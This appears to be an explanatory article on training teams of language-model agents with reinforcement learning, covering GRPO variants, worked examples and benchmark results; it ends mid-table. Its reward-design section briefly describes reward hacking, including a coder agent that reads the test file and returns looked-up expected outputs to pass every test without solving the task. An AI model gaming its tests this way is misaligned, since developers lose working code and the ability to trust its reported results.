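# Reinforcement learning for specialised roles in teams of language-model agents

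## Language-model teams, roles and reinforcement learning

A team of language-model agents is a set of language models, often copies of one model, that split a task and exchange text until they have a result. Each agent is a language model running in a loop that reads inputs and produces messages, tool calls or answers. Its role is its part of the team's work, such as planning, coding or checking. Developers first set these roles only by prompting, with instructions at the top of each agent's input. Since 2025, many research groups have trained agents for their roles with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the scores of its own outputs.

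### A software team made of prompts

Suppose a user asks for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar. The planner, which is prompted to break requests into steps and write no code, produces three steps: sort the bookings by start time, go through them in order, and join any two that overlap. The coder turns the steps into a function. The tester writes unit tests (short programs that call the function on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer), runs them, and sends any failures back to the coder. The loop ends when every test passes or after a set number of rounds. This fixed order of exchanges is the team's workflow.

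All three agents can be the same model, with only their prompts distinguishing the planner from the tester. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, describe this as the predominant design and give the frameworks AutoGen and MetaGPT as examples. *MAS-OPD*, a training method from September 2026, still uses such a team as its untrained baseline, with one frozen model in every role.

Zhao and colleagues found that their prompt-only teams beat a single agent even before training. But developers pretrain most language models independently and do not optimise them for coordination, as Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the calendar example, the plan might not cover the case where one booking ends at ten and the next begins at ten. The coder might then merge the two while the tester expects them to stay separate,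 and neither has learned from past rewards to ask the planner. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024, last revised September 2026) describes a similar weakness in a cooking game by Sun and colleagues in which only one agent knows the recipe. The agents answered requests for help more reliably than they made them.

Failures are common in larger samples too. Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose results Amato summarises, examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks and reported failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, the same project found that teams often gained very little over a single agent. About 42% of the failures were problems of specification and system design, such as ambiguous roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37% were breakdowns between agents.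 *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that many errors arose only after the agents had first read one another's answers.

These numbers alone do not justify training. Pitre and colleagues collected only failures, so their sample shows where runs go wrong but not how often. Cemri and colleagues traced the largest share of failures to how the systems were organised rather than to the models, and changing a model's weights will not add a missing stopping rule. Breakdowns between agents look like a better target for training, because the models themselves withhold information and make conflicting assumptions, and Cemri and colleagues found that simple changes to prompts or protocols did not fix these problems.

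### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

A language model reads a text x and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. It picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning this rule π is the policy, and training changes it by changing the weights behind it.

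Each training cycle starts with rollouts, which are recordings of complete runs on a task. A single model's rollout may be one answer, while a team's rollout includes everything the agents wrote between the request and the final result. A scoring rule gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The update then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model learns from the scores of its own attempts, so it does not need to be shown a correct solution.

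Raw rewards are a poor guide to how large the shift should be. If a model already solves an easy problem 95% of the time, another success provides little information, whereas a success on a problem it solves 10% of the time provides a lot. The advantage corrects for this. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected total reward after action a in situation s, and V is the expected total reward from s when the policy acts as it usually does. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a success has an advantage of 0.05 on the easy problem and 0.9 on the hard one.

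For mathematics and code, a program can often compute the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives an example of each. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For code, a compiler ran the model's program against prepared test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for formatting. Trained with only these rewards, an early version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

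DeepSeek left out the main alternative for these tasks, a neural network trained to grade answers, because its researchers had found such graders susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers intended. It can also happen when a program checks the answers. A program is harder to exploit than a learned grader, but it measures only what its tests cover. If the coder can read the test file, for example, it can return the expected outputs from a lookup table and pass every test without merging any bookings.

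### GRPO, worked by hand

To compute an advantage, training needs an estimate of V, the score to expect. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network for this, typically of a size comparable to the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does away with the second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and lets their average reward serve as the estimate:

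Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards in the group.

Let the coder write four versions of the booking function from one prompt. The first and fourth pass every test and the other two do not, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5. The deviations from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, each of which squares to 0.25; the average of the squares is 0.25, and its root, the standard deviation, is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and fourth versions more probable and the other two less probable, with equal weight. (This follows the convention in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which averages the squares over the group size. Software that divides by one less than the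 group size arrives at advantages of about ±0.87.)

If only the first version passes, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so a rare success moves the weights more than a common one. If all four pass or all four fail, every deviation from the mean is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes nothing to the update.

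Larger groups are more likely to include at least one successful output. *DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 outputs per question and *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16, while Zhao and colleagues sampled four at each step of their team runs. If a model solves a task one time in ten, every output fails in about 66% of groups of four and about 19% of groups of 16.

The advantages enter an objective that the update tries to maximise, here in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* uses:

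J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

E is the average over questions and sampled groups, and G is the number of outputs in a group. The ratio ρᵢ compares the probability of output i under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced it, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the objective stops rising once the output is 1.2 times as probable, which limits how far one lucky group can move the policy. The last term, with weight β, penalises distance from π₀, a reference copy of the model.

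Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, and the comparison is fair because all outputs in the group answer the same prompt. In a team, prompts soon differ between runs, because by the second round the coder's prompt includes its first attempt and the test report on it. Several team methods therefore group outputs by agent and turn.

A LoRA adapter, named after *LoRA* (2021), reduces the resources needed for training by freezing each original weight matrix W, training only two small matrices, B and A, and using W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A team can therefore share one frozen model and keep a separate adapter for each role.

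### The team as a Markov game

One policy and one prompt are not enough to describe a team of several agents. Zhao and colleagues model a team as a Markov game, a formal description of several decision-makers acting on one changing state. The game has the following parts, in slightly adapted notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the software team |
|---|---|---|
| N | the number of agents | three |
| S | the possible states, each a full description of the task at one moment | the request, plan, code, tests and all messages so far |
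| Uᵢ | the actions open to agent i, where one complete output counts as one action | a plan, a version of the function, a set of tests |
| Oᵢ | the observations that can reach agent i | whatever parts of the state the workflow passes on |
| P | the transition rule, by which an action changes the state | new code replaces old code; a test run adds a report |
| rᵢ | the reward of agent i | for the coder, the share of tests its code passes |
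| T | the limit on turns, where each agent acts once per turn | four rounds |

The game is hard because each agent sees only part of the information. For example, the tester may receive the request and the code but not the planner's reasons for a step. Each agent acts on its own history hᵢ, the record of what it has read and written, and the joint policy is the product of the separate policies: π(u | h) = π₁(u₁ | h₁) × π₂(u₂ | h₂) × π₃(u₃ | h₃). When all agents also receive one common reward, the problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses this formulation for language-model teams and treats messages between agents as actions.

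According to Amato, when a single agent observes the whole state, the worst-case effort of finding the best policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The growth becomes essentially exponential if the agent has only a partial view, and essentially doubly exponential if several agents have separate partial views. Training methods for real teams therefore aim to improve policies rather than find provably best ones.

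Two difficulties from older multi-agent reinforcement learning also affect teams of language models. One is non-stationarity, which means that each agent's environment changes as the others learn. The planner and the tester are part of the coder's environment, and if their weights stayed fixed, the coder would face an ordinary single-agent problem. But suppose the coder stops checking inputs because the tester never tries an empty calendar. A few updates later the tester does try one, and skipping the checks, which used to earn reward, now loses it. Amato notes that non-stationarity can prevent convergence in independent Q-learning, a classic method in which each agent separately learns the value of its own actions. Basic policy-gradient methods, the family from which GRPO descends, have a better guarantee. If all the agents update together on the same runs, they reach a local optimum, where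 no small change helps, though the team may still be mediocre.

The other difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out each agent's share of a single team reward. When the booking function passes its tests, the team receives a reward of 1 whether the plan helped or the coder ignored it. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues informally that the contribution of any single decision becomes harder to distinguish from noise as runs grow longer, without estimating how quickly this happens. This is consistent with Liao and colleagues, who report unstable training, inactive agents and inefficient communication when single-agent methods are applied unchanged to teams.

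### From learned roles to written roles and back

Cooperative multi-agent learning predates today's language models. In 2000, Peshkin and colleagues extended a basic policy-gradient method to cooperating agents. From 2017, methods such as VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO used information about the whole team during training, then let each agent act on its own observations. In some of this work, agents already learned roles. ROMA (2020) derived a role from each agent's observations. RODE (2021) grouped actions by their effects, so a role was a set of similar actions rather than a job description.

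By contrast, the prompt-only teams of 2023 and 2024, CAMEL, MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen, used roles written in plain language and rules of interaction fixed by hand. An agent could act as a tester from its first run, but, as Amato observes, these systems did not learn or optimise any reward.

In *Coevolving with the Other You*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of one model, a pioneer and an observer. In their method, CORY, the pioneer answers a question, and the observer reads the question and that answer before writing its own. Each copy receives the sum of the two rewards, so each gains when the other improves. Ma and colleagues tested CORY with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Llama-2 on school mathematics, both small and long outdated models, and found it more stable than PPO on a single model.

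CORY, however, uses a team to train one good model rather than to produce specialists. An observer that can always rely on another answer becomes worse at working alone, so the two copies swap roles periodically. After training, either one can do the task without the other. Training a lasting planner and a lasting tester requires keeping the roles fixed.

Many more methods appeared from 2025. In April, Liao and colleagues proposed MARFT as a general framework. Other methods were for particular workflows, such as MAPoRL, which trained agents that debate, and CURE, which trained a coder together with a unit tester. In October, Zhao and colleagues extended training to games, planning, code and mathematics, both with one model for all roles and with one model per role. Liu, Liang and colleagues adapted GRPO to a single reward for the whole team in their MAGRPO method. Zhang collected this literature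 up to May 2026 and found that nearly all of it had appeared within 18 months, and that most of the multi-agent papers used GRPO as the default algorithm. By then, Kimi K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an agent trained to decide how many other agents to start, up to a hundred.

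## Training several roles together

In joint training, the whole team works on a task together, and every agent is updated using those shared runs. In a team with a planner, a coder and a tester, for example, the coder learns from writing code for that planner's plans, and the tester learns from checking that coder's code. In separate training, developers train each specialist alone and then connect the finished models.

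Separate training avoids non-stationarity, since the coder's environment stays fixed while it learns. But a tester trained alone is never trained on the mistakes its future teammate tends to make, and it can't learn which kind of failure report helps that teammate repair the code.

Zhao and colleagues compared separate and joint training on Plan-Path, in which agents must find a route across a 10 by 10 grid. Their team has a tool agent, which writes and runs code, and a plan agent, which checks the output and issues the moves. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, a single untrained agent solved 5% of the grids. After separate training, the two agents solved 11% and 14.5% on their own and 16% as a team. After joint training, the team solved 96%. Its dialogues showed that the tool agent had learned to write correct search algorithms, while the plan agent interpreted the results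 and corrected the final list of moves.

The untrained team already solved 10%, so separate training added only six points. Training the same team with plain GRPO, without the changes that Zhao and colleagues propose, reached 82%, and those changes added about 14 points more. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from training on team runs. The experiment covers one small model and one puzzle, and the separately trained agents had practised solving whole grids alone, without messages from a partner. Separate training in which each agent practises on recorded messages from a teammate might close some of the gap.

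### Why plain GRPO struggles with a team

GRPO compares outputs fairly only when they respond to the same prompt. When the calendar team runs four times in parallel, only the first agent's opening outputs share a prompt.

This example shows what goes wrong if training compares the later outputs anyway. Suppose two of four runs leave the coder with a nearly finished draft, from which it succeeds 90% of the time, and the other two leave it with a broken draft, from which it succeeds 10% of the time. In each pair, the coder's second attempt succeeds in one run and fails in the other.

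| Draft the coder starts from | Result | Plain GRPO's advantage | Reward minus the success rate expected from that draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly finished | success | +1 | +0.1 |
| nearly finished | failure | −1 | −0.9 |
| broken | success | +1 | +0.9 |
| broken | failure | −1 | −0.1 |

Plain GRPO gives an agent as much credit for finishing a task that was going well as for rescuing one that was going badly. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a bias in the advantages, but policy-gradient theory suggests that the harm is mostly noise, because subtracting the same average from every reward doesn't change the expected direction of the update. With only four or eight runs per task, that noise can still be enough to spoil training.

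Comparing only outputs from identical prompts does not help by itself. After the first turn every prompt is unique, so each output is the only one in its group. Its reward therefore equals the group's mean, and its advantage is zero.

### AT-GRPO step by step

AT-GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2025, creates comparable outputs by branching at every step. The name stands for agent- and turn-wise grouping. For each task, training goes as follows:

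1. Give the first agent its prompt and sample K outputs. Zhao and colleagues used K = 4.
2. Score each output at once, with a mixture of a team reward and a reward for the agent's own part.
3. Compute advantages within these K outputs only, using GRPO's formula, and store all K under a label for the task, the agent and the turn.
4. Carry out the highest-scoring output. The other three stay in the training data, but the run does not continue from them.
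5. Give the next agent a prompt that includes the result, and repeat from step 1. Once every agent has acted, the next turn begins. The run ends when the team solves the task or reaches the turn limit, which was also four.
6. After a batch of tasks, update each policy on the stored groups. A shared policy learns from every agent's groups, and separate policies learn only from their own.

In the calendar example, the coder might write four first drafts that pass 2, 5, 5 and 8 of ten tests. Their mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The tester then reads only the draft that passed eight tests and writes four sets of tests for it. Training compares these four sets only with one another.

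The branching need not increase the amount of text the models generate. Two agents acting for four turns with four samples per turn write 32 outputs, and so do four parallel runs of the same length. In AT-GRPO, the 32 outputs form eight groups of four, each group sharing a prompt, whereas parallel runs share prompts only at the start. Most training software at the time supported a single model, so Zhao and colleagues also built a system that gives each policy its own processors and sends each agent's data to the right policy.

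The method depends on having a useful score after every output. Puzzle checkers and unit tests provide one, but many tasks have no score until the end. The advantage also reflects that immediate score rather than what the output later leads to. A draft that passes six tests but can't be repaired further scores higher than one that passes five and could be fixed with one more line. Because each run continues from the best of four outputs, agents train on better histories than they will have in use, when each writes only one output per turn. Zhao and colleagues argue that choosing the best output greedily concentrates exploration on the decisions that matter for coordination and keeps a balance of good and bad samples.

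### How much the grouping adds

Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B teams with plain GRPO and with AT-GRPO. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Where the last column has two numbers, they are for AT-GRPO with a shared policy and AT-GRPO with a policy for each role.

| Benchmark | Untrained team | Plain GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 by 4) | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0–99.5 |
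| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0–98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0–96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3–33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8–46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0–57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2–40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6–56.8 |

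The difference between AT-GRPO and plain GRPO is largest on Sokoban. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so parallel runs may soon differ greatly in what their later turns can still achieve. A common average is most misleading when runs differ in this way. On Sudoku and Plan-Path, plain GRPO did as well as AT-GRPO.

Plain GRPO lowered the team's score by three to seven points on all six code and mathematics benchmarks. AT-GRPO avoided that loss, but it improved on the untrained team by half a point or less on CodeContests and OlympiadBench. Its clearest gains outside the puzzles were on AIME, which has only 30 problems each year, so a rise from 36.6% to 57% means solving about six more.

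With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, plain GRPO raised the untrained team's scores on all three code benchmarks, for example from 3.6% to 4.8% on CodeContests, and lowered only its OlympiadBench score, by less than a point. Mismatched histories arise with both models, so they cannot fully explain why the larger model got worse.

Zhao and colleagues also enlarged the mathematics team to up to seven agents, with several reasoners and tool users and one judge. On AIME 2024, plain GRPO levelled off at 34.1%, while AT-GRPO's score rose from 18.2% to 47.7% as the team grew. The two-agent team in the main comparison, which used a different workflow, scored higher, at 50% to 57%, so the result is weak evidence for adding agents.

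### When only the joint result has a score

When two agents write different parts of one program, there is nothing to score until the parts are combined. Liu and colleagues designed MAGRPO for this case. It uses a single reward for the joint result because, they argue, separate rewards for each agent need careful design and may give the agents conflicting incentives.

All agents answer at the same time, and the team performs G complete runs of one task. For each run g and turn t, training adds up the joint rewards from that turn to the end, which gives the return R. It then subtracts the group's average:

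Aₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ = Rₜ⁽ᵍ⁾ − mean(Rₜ)

In MAGRPO, every agent's output at a given turn of a run receives the same advantage, which is the run's return at that turn minus the group average. If four runs return 4, 2, 2 and 0, the advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Both agents in the best run receive +2, even if one wrote a function that the other never called. MAGRPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its clipping and its penalty for moving away from the original model. Amato classifies it as Peshkin and colleagues' decentralised policy gradient with a group average as the baseline.

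MAGRPO's group average also replaces a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the whole team's situation. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), such critics are unstable and require a lot of computation at the scale of language models. However, from the second turn on, MAGRPO averages over runs with different histories, a weakness that AT-GRPO removes. Liu and colleagues report that MAGRPO works on short tasks, where histories have little time to diverge.

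In a coding experiment by Liu and colleagues, two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agents wrote a Python function together without communicating. One wrote a helper function and the other the main function. The first benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Some are too small to divide sensibly, so the researchers also assembled CoopHumanEval from problems that two agents can share.

| Share of unit tests passed | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
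|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Untrained pair, main agent reads the helper first | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| MAGRPO, with error reports between turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

The one-turn agents still could not see each other's code, so each must have learned what to expect of the other. Liu and colleagues observed several arrangements that nobody had prescribed. Sometimes the helper did the core work and the main function added a fallback in case the helper was wrong. In other solutions, the main agent split the problem and gave one part to the helper. The reward included a bonus for a main function that used the helper properly, so the agents' cooperation was not entirely unprompted.

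A second experiment trained two Qwen3-1.7B agents to write a short and a detailed summary of the same Reddit post. Training raised their normalised return from 23.2% to 94.5%. This result is weaker evidence of quality, because the reward combined the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap of their vocabulary and the number of transition words. Most of the improvement came from getting the lengths right.

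According to *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MARFT, the framework of Liao and colleagues, treats collaboration as a sequence of decisions and trains it in the style of PPO. In the calendar team, the plan would be the first decision, the code the second and the tests the third, with each agent reading what came before. PPO's second network can estimate the value of each history separately, so training doesn't need a group of identical prompts, but developers have to train that network and rely on its estimates. Liao and colleagues also propose a formalism, Flex-POMDP, for teams whose members act at different times, have different profiles and run on different models. Older multi-agent methods seldom had to handle such teams.

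The available comparison of MARFT and AT-GRPO, by Zhao and colleagues, used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on mathematics problems. The model alone scored 76.8%, and a team trained with MARFT scored 78.7%. The AT-GRPO team scored 87.1%, but it had scored 84.4% before training. About two thirds of its lead over MARFT therefore came from the workflow, which let the agents revise their answers over several turns. The version of MARFT in the comparison allowed each agent only one turn.

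### When some agents act more often than others

The agents in a team may take part unequally in runs that start from the same task. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a team that answers questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it and an answer agent writes the response. Each run receives one reward for the final answer.

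Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with mean μ = 0.75 and standard deviation σ = 0.43. The search agent writes no queries in the first two runs, one in the third and three in the fourth, which fails. Plain GRPO gives the query in the third run an advantage of +0.58 and each query in the fourth −1.73. The search agent's advantages then average −1.15, so its update is large and nearly all in one direction.

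Dr. MAS computes a mean and a standard deviation for each agent k from the runs' rewards, counted once for every output that agent wrote:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

The search agent's four outputs have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean μₖ is 0.25 and their standard deviation σₖ is again 0.43. The successful query now has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each, so the four advantages average zero.

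Feng and colleagues proved how far the common scale can inflate an update. Apart from a correction term that they found to be usually much smaller, the average squared gradient of agent k grows by the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

In the example, this factor is (0.1875 + 0.25) / 0.1875, or 2.33. It is always 1 when each agent has a separate scale. It becomes large if an agent appears mostly in unusually good or unusually bad runs, which is more likely when agents specialise.

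The difference was clearest in a search experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and separate weights for each agent. Under plain GRPO, the team stopped calling the search agent entirely and averaged 28.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% under Dr. MAS. Correcting the standard deviation helped more than correcting the mean in this experiment. Accuracy was 42.9% with each agent's own standard deviation and the common mean, and 39.1% with each agent's own mean and the common standard deviation.

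Feng and colleagues report a 15.2% relative improvement over plain GRPO on search, but the one collapsed team accounts for most of it. The other three search set-ups gained between about 1 and 2.4 percentage points. On mathematics, where a solver and a verifier took turns, four set-ups with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gained between 2.2 and 4.5 points. Dr. MAS seems mainly to protect against a breakdown in training, with a modest benefit when training would have gone well anyway.

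Unlike AT-GRPO, Dr. MAS needs neither intermediate scores nor branching, so developers can apply it to ordinary complete runs. But it leaves more problems unsolved, because an agent's outputs from different turns still share one average even though they answer different prompts. Feng and colleagues also name credit assignment across agents and turns as a remaining source of instability.

### Updating one agent at a time

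All the methods so far update the agents together from the same batch of runs. Each agent's update assumes that its teammates will keep behaving as they did in those runs, but their behaviour has changed by the next batch. Sequential Agent Tuning, introduced in *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by updating the agents one at a time. The team first performs a set of runs, and the algorithm chooses an order for the agents. It updates the first agent while the others stay fixed. Before updating the second, it reweights the recorded runs to account for the first agent's new behaviour. For example, if the updated planner is now only half as likely to write a certain plan, that step counts for about half as much. The algorithm then updates the remaining agents in the same way.

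Each agent also has a limit δ on how far one update may change its behaviour, measured by KL divergence. This is zero when two policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities become more different. If an update exceeds δ, the algorithm undoes it and tries a smaller one.

From these two rules Xie and colleagues derived a lower bound on the improvement in one round of updates:

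J(new) − J(old) ≥ Σᵢ Lᵢ − (2γ / (1 − γ)²) Σᵢ Aₘₐₓ √(δᵢ / 2) − (1 / (1 − γ)) Σᵢ ζᵢ

J is the team's expected total reward, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lᵢ is the estimated gain from updating agent i, given the teammates already updated. The second term penalises the shift in the situations the team meets, and grows with the limits δᵢ and the largest possible advantage Aₘₐₓ. The last term covers errors ζᵢ in the estimated advantages. The bound holds for any order of the agents.

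Xie and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed monotonic improvement, meaning that the team never gets worse. This guarantee holds only if the estimated gains exceed the penalties, and with realistic settings they may not. With three agents, δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and Aₘₐₓ = 1, the second term alone is about 38, although the total reward cannot exceed 10 if each step earns at most 1. A bound this loose supports the general design of small, successive updates but cannot guarantee improvement in a particular training run. In the experiments, the first round of training violated monotonic improvement at rates of 2.5% to 4.7%.

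The paper's main result is that three Qwen3-4B models trained this way beat the much larger Qwen3-32B on AIME, but its reported scores conflict. In the results table, the Qwen3-4B team scores 86.3% on AIME 2024 and 76.7% on AIME 2025. In the accompanying text, those scores belong to a team of Llama models, and the Qwen3-4B team scores 70.3% and 63.4%. A later experiment starts from the Qwen3-4B team with an average score of 56.5 on three benchmarks, which exactly matches the lower scores. If the lower scores are right, the Qwen3-4B team does not beat Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.4% and 72.9%. The main comparison also omits a version of the same team with all members updated at once, so it does not isolate the benefit of taking turns.

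### Replacing one member

Sequential Agent Tuning also lets developers replace one agent with a stronger model without restarting training. An alignment step first blends the new model's output probabilities with those of the agent it replaces until the difference is within the limit. Training then continues as before.

Xie and colleagues replaced two members of a Qwen3-4B team with Qwen3-8B, and the team's score rose from 56.5 to 66.9. A team with the same mixture of models, trained from scratch, reached 66.5. Replacing one member with Llama 3.1-8B lowered the score to 55.9, even though the replacement was twice as large. None of these teams had assigned roles, so the replacements did not have to fill a specialised one. Replacing a trained tester, whose reports the coder has learned to read, could well be harder.

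*TeamTR* (2026) tested skipping the alignment step by replacing the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3-8B after 20 rounds of team training. The team's score on AIME 2024 immediately fell by 18% and recovered only gradually. Aligning the new model on 500 sample prompts beforehand prevented most of the drop. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers the updates after such a replacement but not the replacement itself.

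## One shared model or a separate model for each role

When developers train a team's roles jointly, they can train one shared policy for all the roles or a separate policy, often a LoRA adapter, for each role.

An agent can be specialised by prompt, if its instructions differ from its teammates'; by weights, if it has trained parameters that they lack; or by function, if it contributes something that they cannot replace. Researchers often describe separate policies as the specialised option, but one kind of specialisation does not guarantee another. In the calendar team, the coder and the tester might have separate adapters and still both learn to write the whole booking function, so that either could do the other's job. A single shared model, by contrast, might write sound code under the coder's prompt and find awkward boundary cases under the tester's.

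### Exchanging the trained policies

One way to test whether trained policies have specialised by function is to swap them. The coder's weights get the tester's prompt and vice versa, while the workflow stays the same. If the team's score holds, the two policies are interchangeable despite their different role prompts. If it falls, each policy had learned something that the other lacks.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on Plan-Path, the route-finding puzzle, after training a tool agent and a plan agent with separate Qwen3-1.7B policies. The score fell from 96% to 6%. They concluded that the agents had learned distinct, complementary functions.

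The two policies were not interchangeable, but the reason is less clear, because the roles also differ in prompt and output format. In Plan-Path, the plan agent earns format points for a single move (up, down, left or right), and the tool agent earns them for a list of moves that a program can parse. A policy trained on only one format may produce unusable output under the other role's prompt even if it can find the route.

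When the policies swapped roles, they did about as badly as the untrained team, which solved 10%, so what each had learned in its own role did not help it in the other. But a shared policy trained with the same method also reached 96%, so one set of weights can hold both skills and switch between them based on the prompt.

Training the agents briefly on their new output formats and measuring again would help show why the team performed worse after they exchanged weights. If the team recovered quickly, unfamiliarity with the formats probably caused most of the loss. Exchanging weights cannot test a shared policy, because both roles already use the same weights. Researchers can instead replace one agent with something simpler, such as a fixed rule, and measure how much worse the team performs.

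### What roles gain and lose by sharing weights

If two agents act equally often, a shared policy learns from twice as many outputs as either separate policy would. This helps when the roles need the same skills, but the updates can conflict. Suppose the coder's outputs would move a certain weight by +0.3 and the tester's would move it by −0.2. A shared policy moves it by +0.1, which is too small a change for the coder and in the wrong direction for the tester, whereas separate policies make both changes in full. Different prompts reduce the conflict because a model can learn to respond differently to each, but the same weights still have to produce both roles' behaviour.

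Sharing a model also saves memory. MATPO, for example, trains one model as both planner and worker, so developers need to run only one model. The saving is smaller when the separate policies are only LoRA adapters.

Zhao and colleagues compared both options with Qwen3-1.7B, using AT-GRPO each time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Shared policy | Separate policies |
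|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 |

Separate policies did better than a shared one on all three code benchmarks, by 2.4 points on average. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the coder and tester having very different jobs. In the mathematics team, one agent reasons directly and the other uses a code interpreter. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second agent benefits from the first agent's data because it also has to reason.

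That explanation fits OlympiadBench but not the results with the larger Qwen3-8B. With that model, separate policies beat a shared one on AIME in both years, though only by one or two problems, and the two were almost equal on OlympiadBench. On the puzzles, the choice made little difference with either model.

### A comparison across workflows and model sizes

A much broader comparison appeared in May 2026, by Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* They trained three kinds of team:

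- In Eval-Opt, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or returns it with criticism. The generator has up to three attempts on mathematics and two on code.
- In Voting, three voters answer independently and an aggregator settles on the final answer.
- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues trained each workflow on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each combination once with a shared adapter and once with a separate adapter for each role, for a total of 36 training runs. Even in the separate setting, the three voters shared an adapter, as did the three workers. They used GRPO with eight team runs per problem and gave every agent the same reward for the final answer.

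The control was a single agent trained on the same problems and copied into every role of each workflow. If these copies do as well as the trained team, training agents for specific roles gave no advantage over training one general problem-solver.

The next table shows the percentage of 1,412 mathematics problems solved. The peak is each run's best result within 300 training steps, and the last column compares the two settings at the latest step both runs reached.

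| Workflow | Model | Copies of the single agent | Shared policy, peak | Separate policies, peak | Lead of separate policies at the last common step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval-Opt | 0.6B | 32.8 | 29.5 | 39.5 | +8.6 |
| Eval-Opt | 1.7B | 48.4 | 50.5 | 57.6 | +2.0 |
| Eval-Opt | 4B | 71.9 | 65.8 | 75.2 | +7.8 |
| Voting | 0.6B | 32.1 | 28.3 | 28.5 | −2.3 |
| Voting | 1.7B | 50.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | −5.8 |
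| Voting | 4B | 71.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | −1.9 |
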